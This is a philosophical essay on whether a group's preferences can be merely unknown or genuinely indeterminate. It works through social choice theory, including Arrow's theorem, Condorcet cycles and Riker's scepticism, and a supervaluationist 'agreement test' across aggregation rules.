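# Group views that are unknown and group views that are indeterminate

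## What separates a group view nobody has measured from one that does not exist?

People ascribe beliefs, preferences and intentions to groups as readily as to individuals. They say that the electorate prefers one candidate, the markets expect prices to fall, or the government intends to raise a tax. Philosophers call these ascribed states collective attitudes. When nobody can say what a group's attitude is, the group may have a view that nobody has found out, or there may be no fact about what the group thinks. Pollsters, public officials and developers who train AI systems on many people's preferences run into both situations, and the two can be hard to tell apart.

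An invented case helps to keep them separate. A town has 9,000 adult residents and three open questions.

One is whether the library should open on Sundays. Nearly every resident has a firm opinion about this, and nobody has ever counted.

Another question is what to do with the site of the old mill, which could become a park, housing or a market hall. The town clerk has a complete and honest ranking of the options from every resident, but reasonable ways of counting the rankings give different winners. The park has the most first places, while the market hall wins if second places also earn some credit.

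The last is whether the town should sell the naming rights to its footbridge. No resident has ever given it a thought.

Only the library question is plainly a case of ignorance, which a few weeks of door-to-door surveying would end. A survey would not help with the mill, because the clerk already has every ranking that the residents could supply. A survey about the footbridge would certainly get answers, but some of them would be what survey researchers call non-attitudes, answers from people who had no view until someone asked.

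### The two terms

A group's attitude is *unknown* when it exists but nobody has found out what it is. A question is *indeterminate* for a group when no fact settles the group's attitude to it, however much anyone learns about the group. This can happen because the facts support different answers, as with the mill, or because the relevant facts do not exist yet, as with the footbridge.

Imagine an observer with complete information about the members' minds, the group's rules and its conduct. If one answer about the group's view follows from that information, the view was merely unknown, and if no answer follows, it is indeterminate. This is so even if nobody could actually collect the information. Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, discusses the sentence "In 1916, Russia believed Rasputin was evil", which most hearers would take to be about a majority of Russians.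 Nobody can poll the Russians of 1916, but some proportion of them thought he was evil, whether or not anyone can find out what it was.

The two conditions can also stack. Before the clerk collected the rankings, nobody knew that the mill question was indeterminate.

Philosophers who study vagueness make a similar distinction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains with the word "obese". A boy may be a borderline case to someone judging by eye, but his mother can settle the question by calculating his body mass index. He is a borderline case only relative to judging by eye. He would be an absolute borderline case if no possible method could settle the question, and the problem would then probably lie in the concept rather than the measurements.

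### Ties, indifference, disagreement and vague wording

Several ordinary situations resemble indeterminacy and are something else.

A small improvement to one option breaks a tie, but it need not settle the order of two options that have no ranking. If 4,500 residents want Sunday opening and 4,500 do not, majority rule gives a definite result, a tie, and one resident changing sides would break it. In the mill case, adding a drinking fountain to the plan for the park might lead a few residents to move the park up their lists, but the two ways of counting could still disagree.

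Indifference is also an attitude. If all 9,000 residents have considered the library's hours and would be content either way, then the town is indifferent, and an official who tosses a coin acts in line with their views. The residents' silence about the footbridge does not justify a coin toss in the same way.

A group whose members disagree can still have a clear view if everyone accepts what counts as a group view, but often they do not. Broncano-Berrocal's *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief* uses the example of the British vote of 52 to 48 percent to leave the European Union. Some people would accept the headline that Britons believe the country should leave, while others would say that 52 percent is not enough. They disagree about how large a share is needed to say "Britons", though neither side is missing any information about the voters.

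The wording of a question can also leave a group's view unclear. "Should the council keep large lorries off the high street?" may have no clear answer simply because "large" is vague. If the question specified a weight instead, the residents' views might be quite definite.

Ambiguity in the claim about the group is harder to spot. Pettigrew finds three places where it enters even when a speaker clearly means to summarise the members' beliefs: which members count, what share of them must agree, and whether to count their conclusions or the grounds for them. He illustrates the last with a factory where 100 testers watch the same 100 safety tests on a batch of pencil sharpeners. Each tester believes that the batch passed every test except one, a different one for each tester. So no tester believes that the batch is safe, yet for each test, 99 of the 100 believe that the batch passed it. The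 group therefore believes the batch is safe if we count grounds, as Pettigrew thinks is right here, but not if we count conclusions. An observer could know what every tester believes and still need to ask the speaker which was meant.

In the mill example, "the town prefers the park" may only be ambiguous, with one meaning for each way of counting. A speaker could then remove the ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended. This explanation is partly right, but how far it applies depends on what kind of attitude the speaker has in mind.

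### Aggregate, common and corporate attitudes

List (2014), in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, separates three things that everyday talk runs together.

An *aggregate attitude* is a summary of the members' attitudes, produced by some rule such as majority or average. One of List's examples is "The current generation of teenagers likes Facebook." The members need not act together, think of themselves as a group, or answer a questionnaire. In a prediction market, where people trade bets on an election, the price of a bet can be treated as the market's degree of belief in the outcome. List holds that it is a mistake to look for a fact about a group's aggregate attitude independently of any rule. He cites the political scientist William Riker, who argued in 1982 that there is no "will of the people" apart from the voting procedure.

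"The town prefers the park, going by first places" is true, and the clerk can prove it. "The town prefers the park", with no rule stated or understood, is indeterminate unless something singles out one rule as the right one. Naming a rule replaces the original question with a more exact one that has an answer, but it does not show that the original question had that answer all along.

A *common attitude* is one that every member holds, that every member believes every other member holds, and so on through further levels of beliefs about beliefs. Money depends on common attitudes, since a banknote has its value because people believe in it and believe that others do. One dissenter in 9,000 is enough to rule out a common attitude, so on most public questions it is a determinate fact that none exists. Even if every resident wants Sunday opening, there is no common attitude if each supposes that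 the neighbours are against it. List cites real cases of such misperception, including a survey which suggested that most white American adults in 1968 grossly overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation.

A *corporate attitude* belongs to an organised group that acts as an agent. The United States Supreme Court, a company and a state are plausible examples. The people in Times Square at noon are not, because they have no structure through which to form and pursue a goal. On List's account, a corporate belief or desire is whatever state of the organisation guides its actions as beliefs and desires guide a person's. Members need not share it. A state may act, through its intelligence services, on beliefs about matters most citizens have never considered.

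A group can therefore have one kind of attitude on a question and lack another. If a council officer had once written into the property manual that the footbridge's name is not for sale, and the council's staff acted on the manual, the town as a corporate body would have a position. The residents would still have no aggregate attitude, because there would be nothing to aggregate. In the library example, the residents may have a majority view even though the council has never taken the subject up. Anyone who asks "what does the town think?" without saying which kind of attitude they mean may get two correct and opposite answers.

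### Two precedents

The same confusion arose earlier in other fields, about the beliefs of a single person. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, considered people who cannot put an exact number on how likely something is. Theorists often represent such a person by a set of probability functions, each of which assigns exact numbers. Levi pointed out that the set can mean two things. On what he called the black box reading, the person has one exact probability function, the set lists the candidates for it, and the probability is *imprecise* only because our measurements are crude. On the permissibility reading, the person's state of mind itself allows several functions, so there is no single one to find and the probability is *indeterminate*.

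He used an urn to show that the difference matters for how people should choose. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A person may bet $100 on red or on black. Separately, the person may bet $100 on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow". Many people naturally choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second. Let *b* be the probability of black. Red has probability 1/3, so it is the better bet only if *b* is below 1/3. "Black or yellow" has probability 2/3 and "red or yellow" has 1 − *b*, so "black or yellow" is better only if *b* is above 1/3. No single value of *b* supports both choices, so the pair is a mistake if the person has one hidden *b*. But the pair breaks no rule if every value from 0 to 2/3 is permissible, because each chosen bet is then better on some permissible value.

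Levi was writing about individuals, so applying his point to groups is an analogy, though a close one. A file might contain two rankings of the mill options, one from each way of counting. It would look the same whether the rankings were two guesses about what the town really prefers or two acceptable statements of what it prefers. More evidence should eliminate at least one ranking in the first case, but nobody should expect it to eliminate either in the second. Levi also noted a halfway position in a footnote: a person can make decisions as if there were one hidden function without claiming that there is one. He set it aside because it made no difference to his argument.

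The economist Amartya Sen drew a similar contrast for rankings by value, which he restated in his lecture *Reason and Justice* (Sen 2016). A ranking is incomplete when it leaves some pair of options unranked. The gap is *tentative* if more information or thought could close it. Sen's example is Buridan's ass, the donkey in the fable that starved between two haystacks. One stack was very probably bigger, but the donkey could not work out which. The gap is *assertive* if reasoning has gone as far as it can and the conclusion is that neither option is at least as good as the other. Here Sen's example is a man who can prevent either the destruction of the ancient city of Nineveh, with nobody killed, or the murder of a thousand people elsewhere. Even after thinking it through, the man may neither rank one above the other nor judge them equally bad.

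The library is like the haystacks, and the mill may be like Nineveh. The footbridge doesn't fit either precedent well. Residents could probably close the gap in their views by thinking about it, so in Sen's terms the gap looks tentative. But residents who think about the footbridge for the first time form a new view rather than finding one they already had, as the donkey would have done by measuring the hay.

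### The view that every gap is ignorance

Some philosophers would reject the mill example as described. Epistemicism, which Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen defended for vague words, treats apparent indeterminacy as ignorance of a hidden fact. MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, divides it into the thesis that every sentence someone can use to make a literal assertion is either true or false, and the thesis that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. On this view, some exact height separates tall people from the rest. Epistemicists usually explain our ignorance of the boundary by saying that it depends on everyone's use of the word in a way too complicated to survey, so any belief about its exact position could easily have been false.

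The view is less strange than it sounds, because its opponents face a similar problem. If they say that "he is tall" is neither true nor false of men of middling height, they still need a shortest man of whom it is true, and they cannot identify him either.

Epistemicism, applied to groups, implies that the town prefers one use of the mill site and that nobody can tell which. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, argued that epistemicists must give a reason to believe that the hidden cut-offs exist and explain why we cannot locate them or even clearly conceive of doing so. For a group, giving that reason means saying what the hidden fact would consist in.

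The hidden fact might lie in the residents' minds. The clerk's rankings leave out how strongly each person feels, for instance, which researchers could study. If strength of feeling decided the matter, the town's view on the mill would turn out to have been unknown. But somebody would again have to choose a rule, this time for comparing and combining the strength of different residents' feelings. The hidden fact might instead lie in the town's institutions, such as a forgotten charter that prescribes a method of counting. It would then be a fact about the town as a corporate body, and anyone could learn it by reading the charter. For the footbridge, the hidden fact might be what the residents would say if they considered the matter. That is a serious candidate if every fair way of raising the subject would produce the same majority. If the majority would depend on who spoke first, the epistemicist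 has to say which imagined discussion reveals the town's real view, and nothing about the residents seems to pick one out.

That leaves the meaning of the word "prefers". An epistemicist can say that the way people use "the town prefers" selects one rule of counting, though nobody knows which, and that applying this rule to the clerk's rankings gives the answer. This is consistent, but it means we are ignorant about the English language rather than about the town. Two towns with the same residents' opinions and the same institutions would have the same preference, and surveying either town would not reveal it.

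MacFarlane's case against hidden boundaries makes even this doubtful. A speaker looking at a row of eleven apples, from 52 to 92 millimetres across, may ask for "the large apple" or "a few of the large apples" without misusing the word "large". Speakers seldom have an exact threshold in mind, so hearers cannot be expected to recognise one. Speakers and hearers do share constraints, such as that any apple bigger than one they have already called large is also large. Talk about groups seems similar. People who say "the town prefers the park" rarely have a counting rule in mind, but none of them would say the town prefers an option that every resident ranked last.

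People can declare a question indeterminate too early. One can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, though many people would say the question has no answer. The philosopher Israel Scheffler concluded from such cases that inquiry should never stop because a question seems indeterminate. Most of his colleagues do not go that far, but it is hard to deny that anyone who calls a group's view indeterminate should be able to say which facts are known and why they do not settle it. For the mill, that means showing that 9,000 complete rankings do not settle the town's preference.

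## Do the members' full preferences settle what the group prefers?

With only two options, the members' preferences usually settle what the group prefers. If 5,200 of the town's residents want the library open on Sundays and 3,800 do not, then by majority rule the town prefers Sunday opening, and there is a good argument for accepting that result. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only way of counting that accepts every combination of votes, treats the voters alike, treats the two options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie. Anyone who wants a larger majority, because they think 52 percent is too few to speak of what Britons believe, has to give up at least one of these conditions.

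With three or more options, the argument no longer works, because theorists have found similar proofs in favour of more than one rule, and those rules can give different results.

### Three winners from one set of rankings

In *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory*, Mackie (2006) describes 100 voters and three candidates. Forty voters rank A first, B second and C last. Another 35 rank C first, B second and A last, and the remaining 25 rank B first, C second and A last. Suppose every ranking is honest and we have all 100 of them. Theorists call a list of everyone's rankings a profile. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns a profile into a group ranking or choice.

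Plurality rule counts only first-place votes. A wins with 40, against 35 for C and 25 for B, although the other 60 voters all put A last.

Instant runoff repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers each of that option's ballots to the voter's next choice, until some option has a majority. Here it removes B, whose 25 ballots go to C, and C beats A by 60 to 40.

Pairwise majority compares the options two at a time. B beats A by 60 to 40 and beats C by 65 to 35, and C beats A by 60 to 40. B is therefore a Condorcet winner, an option that no other option beats in a pairwise contest. The term is named after the eighteenth-century French theorist Nicolas de Condorcet.

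The Borda count, which Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda defended, gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, though other weights could be chosen. A gets 80 points, all from its 40 supporters. B gets 40 + 35 + 50 = 125, and C gets 70 + 25 = 95, so B wins. B's total is the sum of its votes in its two pairwise contests, 60 and 65, which helps explain why the two rules agree here. They can disagree on other profiles.

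We know every voter's full preferences, and each candidate wins under some familiar rule. The group may still have a preference, because B has a strong claim. We can place the candidates on a line, with A at one end, B in the middle and C at the other end, so that every voter likes candidates less the further they are from that voter's favourite. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when preferences fit this pattern, called single-peaked, majority preferences never form a cycle and the middle voter's favourite beats every rival head-to-head. Here the middle voters favour B, so B beats both A and C.

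A supporter of C could reply that only a quarter of the voters put B first. That may be a weak reply, but the dispute is now about which rule should determine the group's preference. As with the mill, more interviews would not settle it.

### When every option loses to another

The case for B is that it beats both rivals, but with some sets of preferences, no option does. Suppose 34 members rank A, B, C, 33 rank B, C, A, and 33 rank C, A, B. Then 67 members prefer A to B, 67 prefer B to C, and 66 prefer C to A. Each member's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Condorcet described this possibility in 1785.

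Each contest has a winner by about two to one, so the group has not tied. Whatever the group chooses, about two-thirds of its members would have preferred one particular alternative.

Other rules still produce a winner. A has 34 first places to 33 each for B and C, and 101 Borda points to B's 100 and C's 99. If a single member of the largest bloc had ranked B, C, A instead, both rules would have chosen B. It is hard to see A's one-point lead as revealing what the group really wanted when 66 of the 100 members prefer C to A.

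A committee that votes on two options at a time will also get a result, but the result depends on the order. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A. If C meets A first, C wins and then loses to B. The option that enters last wins each time, so a chair who knows the rankings can pick the result by picking the order. Members can counter this by voting against their real preferences. If A meets B first, the 34 members who like C least could vote for B even though they prefer A. B would then beat A and go on to beat C, which gives them their second choice instead of their last.

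### What Arrow's theorem proves

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any rule could avoid this kind of trouble. He set five conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of consistent individual rankings (universal domain).
- It produces a complete and consistent group ranking, which may include ties but contains no cycles (ordering).
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group (the weak Pareto principle).
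- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single member's preferences always prevail (non-dictatorship).

Arrow proved that, with at least three options and two members, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority fails only on ordering, as the cycle shows. Plurality rule fails on independence. If the 25 of Mackie's 100 voters who rank B, C, A swap B and C, then A goes from leading C by 40 to 35 to trailing by 40 to 60, even though none of them has changed their mind about A and C.

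The theorem is about rules, so by itself it implies nothing about any particular group. There is no difficulty if a group's members all rank the options the same way, or if their preferences are single-peaked. The theorem also assumes that a rule may use only the members' rankings. Amartya Sen took the theorem to show that social decisions need more information, such as measures of welfare that can be compared between people, but Arrow thought such comparisons were meaningless.

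The theorem rules out an easy defence of the claim that a group always has a will, which is to point to a rule that meets all five conditions and say that its result is always what the group prefers. A defender has to drop a condition, and each choice has drawbacks.

One could stop requiring a complete ranking. A rule that ranks one option above another only when every member does is consistent and meets the other conditions. But it leaves every pair unranked in both of the profiles above, and someone who believes in indeterminacy would expect such gaps in the group's ranking.

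Mackie would drop independence, which he says almost all subjects in behavioural experiments reject. *Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding 2006) examines an example Mackie uses to support the Borda count. Nine guests must share one kind of drink, chosen from six. Five guests from a business school rank beer first and coffee second. The other four are teetotal theologians, who rank coffee first and beer last. Beer beats coffee by five votes to four, but coffee wins on Borda points by 40 to 25, which seems the more considerate result.

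Dowding then adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list. The business school ranks them just below beer, and the theologians rank them below everything else, including beer. Beer now wins by 61 to 56, which leaves the theologians with nothing to drink. The Borda count had seemed to measure how much they minded about alcohol, but the scores depended on how many drinks were on the list. Dowding accepts that there are good reasons for preferring some rules to others, but he denies that any rule based on rankings alone is obviously the true representation of what a group wants.

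### Riker's case for an empty popular will

William Riker, whom List cites, used these results to make the best-known sceptical argument in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). He used "populism" to mean the view that what the people want ought to be policy, and that the people are free when their wishes are law.

Riker starts from the fact that different voting rules can pick different winners from the same preferences. Each rule meets some condition of fairness, so he sees no objective way to say which one finds the true winner. Pierre Lemieux, in a sympathetic review for the Cato Institute, recalls Riker's example of the 1860 American presidential election. Abraham Lincoln won with about 40 percent of the vote, but Riker argued that he would have lost to Stephen Douglas, or perhaps John Bell, under other methods.

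Riker then turns to cycles and Arrow's theorem, and concludes from them that any method except dictatorship can give incoherent results. He adds later theorems by Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield, which he takes to mean that majority voting can lead to almost any outcome when policies differ in several respects.

The last step in Riker's argument is that voting can be manipulated. Politicians can control which options come to a vote and in what order, and voters can misstate their preferences. Because this can happen under any voting method, Riker argues, an observer can never be sure that a result reflects what voters sincerely want. He concludes that populism fails "merely because it is empty" (quoted in Ingham 2013, *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*). He thinks voting is useful only for letting citizens remove officials, a position he called the liberal view of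 democracy.

Dowding points out that Riker's argument contains two claims: there is no such thing as the will of the people, and we cannot tell whether a vote reflects it. Riker moved between them. When he wrote that "we do not know and cannot know what the people want", he was describing ignorance, which suggests that the people do want something. When he called populism empty, he was denying that they do.

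The Lincoln example mixes the unknown with the indeterminate. The voters of 1860 did not rank the candidates, so anyone who works out the result under another voting method has to guess their second choices. Complete rankings might show that the methods really disagreed, or that Lincoln won under most of them. Without those rankings, part of the apparent indeterminacy is only missing information.

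### How often do majorities run in a circle?

Mackie's main reply is that Riker's troubles are rare. Early estimates of how often cycles occur assumed an "impartial culture", in which every possible ranking is equally likely. Under that assumption, cycles are at their most likely, and they become more likely as the electorate grows. Mackie says that with any departure from it, they become less likely as the number of voters rises. People live in the same world and care about many of the same things, so their rankings are somewhat similar. Mackie reports that cycles are absent or trivial in measurements of citizens' preferences, and that the common voting rules tend to give the same result for real preferences.

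Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) also re-examines the historical cases in which Riker and other political scientists had claimed to find cycles or manipulation. Riker had argued, for instance, that in 1902 someone manipulated the agenda to keep a constitutional amendment on the popular election of senators off the Senate floor. Mackie argues that each alleged case of agenda manipulation he examines either did not happen or rests on very weak evidence. Dowding, who rejects much of the book's theory, calls this historical work its finest part. But he notes that Charles Plott and Michael Levine demonstrably steered a flying club's decision about which aircraft to buy, and that Mackie left this case out because he found it distasteful.

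Riker's reasoning about manipulation also has a gap. Manipulation may be able to go undetected in any single vote, but it does not follow that it could go undetected in all of them. And an official who successfully rigs an agenda must have a good idea of what the voters want, which Riker says nobody can know. *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* bluntly asks which major issues the problem affects and whether the minimum wage could really turn out to be unpopular.

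Ingham thinks Mackie claims too much, because "cycle" has two meanings. In the dynamic sense, a group cycles when it adopts one policy after another and returns to where it began. In the static sense, the members' preferences contain a circle of majorities, whether or not anyone votes. Mackie cites laboratory experiments in which groups reached stable decisions, but the researchers had designed those experiments to contain static cycles, to see how committees behave without a Condorcet winner. The stable outcomes therefore do not show that the groups had a collective favourite.

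Ingham also argues that static cycles should be normal when a legislature divides a budget among three purposes. Suppose that each member has an ideal division and prefers compromises between two divisions to the one they like less. Then a Condorcet winner almost never exists, and when one does, an arbitrarily small change in preferences can remove it. By contrast, if the legislature is choosing one tax rate and each member prefers rates closer to their own ideal, the middle member's ideal is a Condorcet winner.

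When three people divide a dollar by majority vote and each wants as much as possible, every division loses to some other, because two members can always do better by taking from the third. An equal split loses to 50 cents each for two of them, which in turn loses to 60 cents for one of the pair and 40 for the person left out. The studies of real electorates that found no clear evidence of cycles looked at short lists of options, so their results do not apply to choices like this.

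Mackie notes that some legislatures settle such divisions by giving everybody a share, perhaps because members care about fairness. If they do, the selfish preferences in the example are not their real ones, and the circle may disappear. He also cites work suggesting that when many voters cluster around the centre, majority outcomes stay in a small central region. A legislature might then clearly prefer a moderate budget to an extreme one but have no definite preference between two moderate budgets.

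Other theorists hope that discussion will end cycles by bringing members to see the options along a single line. Cynthia Farrar and her colleagues found that discussion moved preferences in that direction, but Ingham replies that the group they studied already had a Condorcet winner. And if discussion did end a group's cycle, the group would have formed a new preference rather than discovered one it already had, just as residents do when they consider the footbridge for the first time.

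### Votes as evidence

Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn replied to Riker in 1986. According to Schwartzberg's (2015) summary in *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges*, they argued that a populist could hold that the popular will exists independently of the vote and that a vote merely provides evidence of what it is. The populist need not think that there is a popular will on every subject. If two voting rules gave different results, at least one result would be wrong, but there could still be a popular will, just as a room still has a temperature when two thermometers disagree.

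Condorcet's jury theorem shows how good such evidence can be. Suppose a question has a correct answer, each voter has the same better-than-even chance of finding it, and the voters' errors are independent given the facts. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65 percent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98 percent. As the number of voters grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100 percent.

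Riker's argument against populism applies only if the general will consists of citizens' preferences. Dowding observes that Riker first defined the general will as the objectively correct common interest, which citizens' votes would help to compute, and then switched to defining it by their preferences.

However, this reply requires a fact, independent of the votes, for the votes to track. *Metaethical Dilemma of Epistemic Democracy* argues that the theorem's conditions fail whether or not that fact depends on people's opinions. If it is a moral truth that doesn't, it is doubtful that voters do better than chance at finding it. If convention or majority opinion makes the answer correct, we cannot expect voters to be both competent and sincere.

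Coleman and Ferejohn's reply has a further limit when the question is what a group prefers. Suppose A, B and C are bridge designs and the question is which is safest. The 100 rankings are then evidence about the bridges, and they may help us find the safest design even though the rules disagree. But the safest design is a fact about engineering, and the group could prefer a different one. When the question is about the members' own preferences, we already have all 100 rankings, and the votes can't be evidence of anything more unless the group's preference is some further fact. Coleman and Ferejohn leave room for such a fact but don't say what it is.

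### Popular control without a popular will

Ingham accepts for the sake of argument that the popular will is empty, but claims that Riker drew the wrong political conclusion from this. Riker thought the result undermined the case for direct democracy but not the case for elections, because elections need only allow voters to remove officials. Mackie had objected that if votes mean nothing, Riker's liberalism amounts to removing officials at random.

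Ingham sharpens the objection with an absurd electoral rule under which an incumbent leaves office only if a challenger wins a majority and 100 dice then all come up six. It is still possible for voters to remove officials under this rule. The natural complaint is that politicians would have no reason to do what voters want, but Riker cannot make that complaint if there is no such thing as what voters want.

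He compares citizens to the people in a taxi. The driver controls where the car goes by steering it, even if the driver's preferences are circular and the car goes round in circles. The passenger controls the destination only indirectly, because the driver goes where the passenger wants, so a passenger with no coherent wishes has no control. Citizens who vote on laws in an assembly are like the driver. Those who only elect representatives are like the passenger, so explaining their control requires some account of what they collectively want.

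This shows that a group can act without a popular will that summarizes its members' preferences. It does not vindicate the idea of such a will, and Ingham does not claim that it does. Thomas Hobbes, whom Ingham cites, took the will of a democratic people to be whatever its assembly enacts by majority. In List's terms, an assembly that passes a law has a corporate attitude, even if its members' preferences are cyclic and yield no clear aggregate attitude. In such a case, the vote creates the group's position rather than reporting an earlier one.

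### Which of Riker's steps concern existence?

If an observer knows every member's honest ranking, strategic voting no longer matters, because it only makes the recorded votes a poor guide to those rankings. Riker's point about manipulation therefore shows at most that we don't know what the group prefers, and Mackie gives good reasons to think that this ignorance is often slight. Agenda control can matter even when everyone votes honestly, because in a cycle the order of voting decides the result. But the chair's power comes from the cycle, which is in the members' rankings whether or not the committee ever meets. Swings in policy from one election to the next are even weaker evidence of indeterminacy, because voters may have changed their minds.

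Even when all the members' preferences are known, voting rules can still disagree and cycles can still occur. An observer who knows the 40, 35 and 25 rankings still needs a reason to prefer one rule, though B's two clear victories may provide one. With the 34, 33 and 33 rankings, that reason is gone. These cases support indeterminacy only for groups whose members' preferences produce such problems, but Riker needed a conclusion about the people in general. Arrow's theorem does not establish that conclusion, because it guarantees only that each rule violates some condition for some possible profile, and a given electorate may never come near such a profile. Riker is most likely to be right about cases like Ingham's legislature, which has a budget to divide. When a town faces a yes-or-no question about library hours, his argument gives no reason to doubt the majority's preference, though someone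 still has to count to find out what it is.

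## Does agreement among reasonable rules show that a group has a preference?

Voting rules that disagree about one pair of options can agree about another. If all 9,000 residents ranked the park first, no familiar rule would choose housing for the mill site. This suggests a more moderate view than Riker's claim that disagreement between rules leaves the popular will empty. On the moderate view, a group has a preference wherever the reasonable rules agree and lacks one wherever they conflict.

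### The agreement test

Call an aggregation rule admissible if it counts as a reasonable reading of "what the group prefers". Let *P* be the members' profile, *R* the set of admissible rules, and *r*(*P*) the ranking that a rule *r* produces from the profile. The agreement test then has three possible results for options *x* and *y*:

- The group determinately prefers *x* to *y* if *r*(*P*) ranks *x* above *y* for every rule *r* in *R*.
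- The group determinately does not prefer *x* to *y* if no rule in *R* ranks *x* above *y*.
- In every other case, it is indeterminate whether the group prefers *x* to *y*.

The agreement test is modelled on a theory of vagueness called supervaluationism. Nobody has fixed the exact height at which a man becomes tall, but 180, 181 and 182 centimetres might all be acceptable cutoffs. Supervaluationists hold that a vague claim is true if it holds on every acceptable way of making it precise, false if it holds on none, and otherwise neither. So it is true that a man of two metres is tall, but neither true nor false that a man of 181 centimetres is, because he counts as tall on only some of the cutoffs. Unlike epistemicists, supervaluationists do not think there is an unknown correct cutoff. The agreement test treats each admissible rule as one way of making "the group prefers" precise.

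A simpler theory would give unsettled claims a third truth-value and work out the truth-value of a longer claim from those of its parts. Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* argues that this approach fails because of what it calls penumbral connection, the logical links that hold between vague claims even in borderline cases. Suppose it is unsettled whether a group prefers A to B or B to A. "The group prefers A to B and B to A" is false, because no ranking puts each above the other, but "The group prefers A to B and A to B" is unsettled. The parts of both sentences have the third truth-value, so the simpler theory has to treat the two sentences alike. The agreement test can distinguish them because it checks each sentence against one whole ranking at a time.

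People who use this test can still misunderstand each other. Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, distinguishes two standards for a valid argument. On the more popular global standard, the conclusion must hold on every precise reading if the premises hold on every precise reading. On the local standard, which Varzi defends, the conclusion must hold on each precise reading where the premises hold. The argument "The group prefers B to A, so every admissible rule ranks B above A" is valid on the global standard but not on the local one, since B may lead on Borda points and trail on first places. Someone who says "the group prefers B" may mean that all the rules agree, or may be relying on one of them.

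### Why the agreed ranking has gaps

Each rule produces a consistent ranking, so if every rule ranks *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, every rule also ranks *x* above *z*. The agreed preferences are therefore transitive. They are usually incomplete, because a conflict between any two rules over a pair leaves that pair unranked.

This argument works only if every rule produces a ranking, and pairwise majority does not always produce one. In the earlier cycle, with blocs of 34, 33 and 33 members, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Borda count ranks them A, B, C. The two rules agree on A over B and on B over C, but they conflict over A and C. If they are the only admissible rules, the agreed preferences are not transitive, so a supporter of the test has to either exclude pairwise majority for profiles where it cycles or accept that a group's preferences can be intransitive.

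An economist's version of the test is older than its use for voting rules. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) observed that economists had considered only two extreme views, that we can fully compare one person's welfare with another's or that we cannot compare them at all. Many ordinary judgments need something in between. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) gave the example of Nero, who might have gained something from the burning of Rome. We can be confident that the other Romans lost more in total, even though we cannot place everyone's welfare on one exact scale.

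Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, sets out Sen's model, in which we multiply each person's gain or loss by a weight and add up the results. The model uses a set of acceptable lists of weights rather than one fixed list. The set is a convex cone, which means that rescaling an acceptable list, or mixing two, gives another acceptable list. One outcome is better than another if its weighted total is higher on every list in the set.

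Suppose Nero gains 10 units from the fire and ten other Romans lose 5 units each. If each person's weight may lie anywhere from a half to 2, Nero's gain counts for at most 20 and the losses for at least 25, so the fire is worse on every weighting. If the weights may run from a third to 3, Nero's gain could count for 30 and the losses for only about 17, so the comparison has no settled answer. Allowing every positive weight would leave only the rankings that nobody's interests oppose, while a single list of weights would rank everything. Sen claims that quite limited comparability is often enough for the decision at hand.

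Later economists varied the model. Blackorby (1975), in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, gave people more say over the pairs of options they felt more strongly about, relative to some norm. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, used incomplete rankings for problems such as pandemic response, where people disagree about how much inequality matters.

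Sen's model ranks outcomes by welfare, which may differ from what a group prefers. It also leaves open the question Levi raised about probabilities, because it produces the same incomplete ranking whether one list of weights is correct but unknown or no list is correct. Pivato describes the weights as an *unknown* member of the set, which suggests that one list is correct. But he also says that a society's conflicting values may make some incompleteness inevitable, in which case there may be no correct list.

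### How much is second place worth?

The test gives a stark result for Mackie's 100 voters, of whom 40 rank the candidates A, B, C, 35 rank them C, B, A, and 25 rank them B, C, A. Following Saari (1999), in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, give each first place 1 point, each second place *s* points and each third place nothing, where *s* lies between 0 and 1. Plurality rule has *s* = 0 and the Borda count has *s* = 1/2. The totals are:

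- A: 40
- B: 25 + 75*s*
- C: 35 + 25*s*

When *s* is 0.2, all three candidates have 40 points. Below 0.2 the ranking is A, C, B, and above it the ranking reverses to B, C, A. If every value of *s* is admissible, the group therefore has no determinate preference between any two of the candidates.

B wins on 80 percent of the values of *s*, but this doesn't show that the group mostly prefers B, because the percentage depends on how we describe the rules. We could instead describe them by how many times more a first place is worth than a second. B then wins for multiples from 1 to 5, and A wins for every multiple above 5, however large. The profile gives no reason to prefer either description.

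We do not have to try every set of points to find the pairs on which all scoring rules agree. As Saari (2008), in *Mathematics and Voting*, points out, any scoring rule is a mixture of simple rules that each give one point to everything in a voter's top *k* places. Suppose there are *n* options and the points run from *w*₁ = 1 down to *w*ₙ = 0. Write *T*ₖ(*x*) for the number of voters who put *x* in their top *k*. The total for *x* is then

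(*w*₁ − *w*₂)*T*₁(*x*) + (*w*₂ − *w*₃)*T*₂(*x*) + … + (*w*ₙ₋₁ − *w*ₙ)*T*ₙ₋₁(*x*).

None of the brackets is negative, so if *x* has at least as many top-*k* placings as *y* for every *k*, *y* cannot score higher than *x* under any scoring rule. If *y* has more for some *k*, *y* scores higher under the rule that gives one point for each top-*k* placing and none for lower places. For *x* to be strictly ahead under every rule, it needs more top-*k* placings than *y* for every *k* from 1 to *n* − 1.

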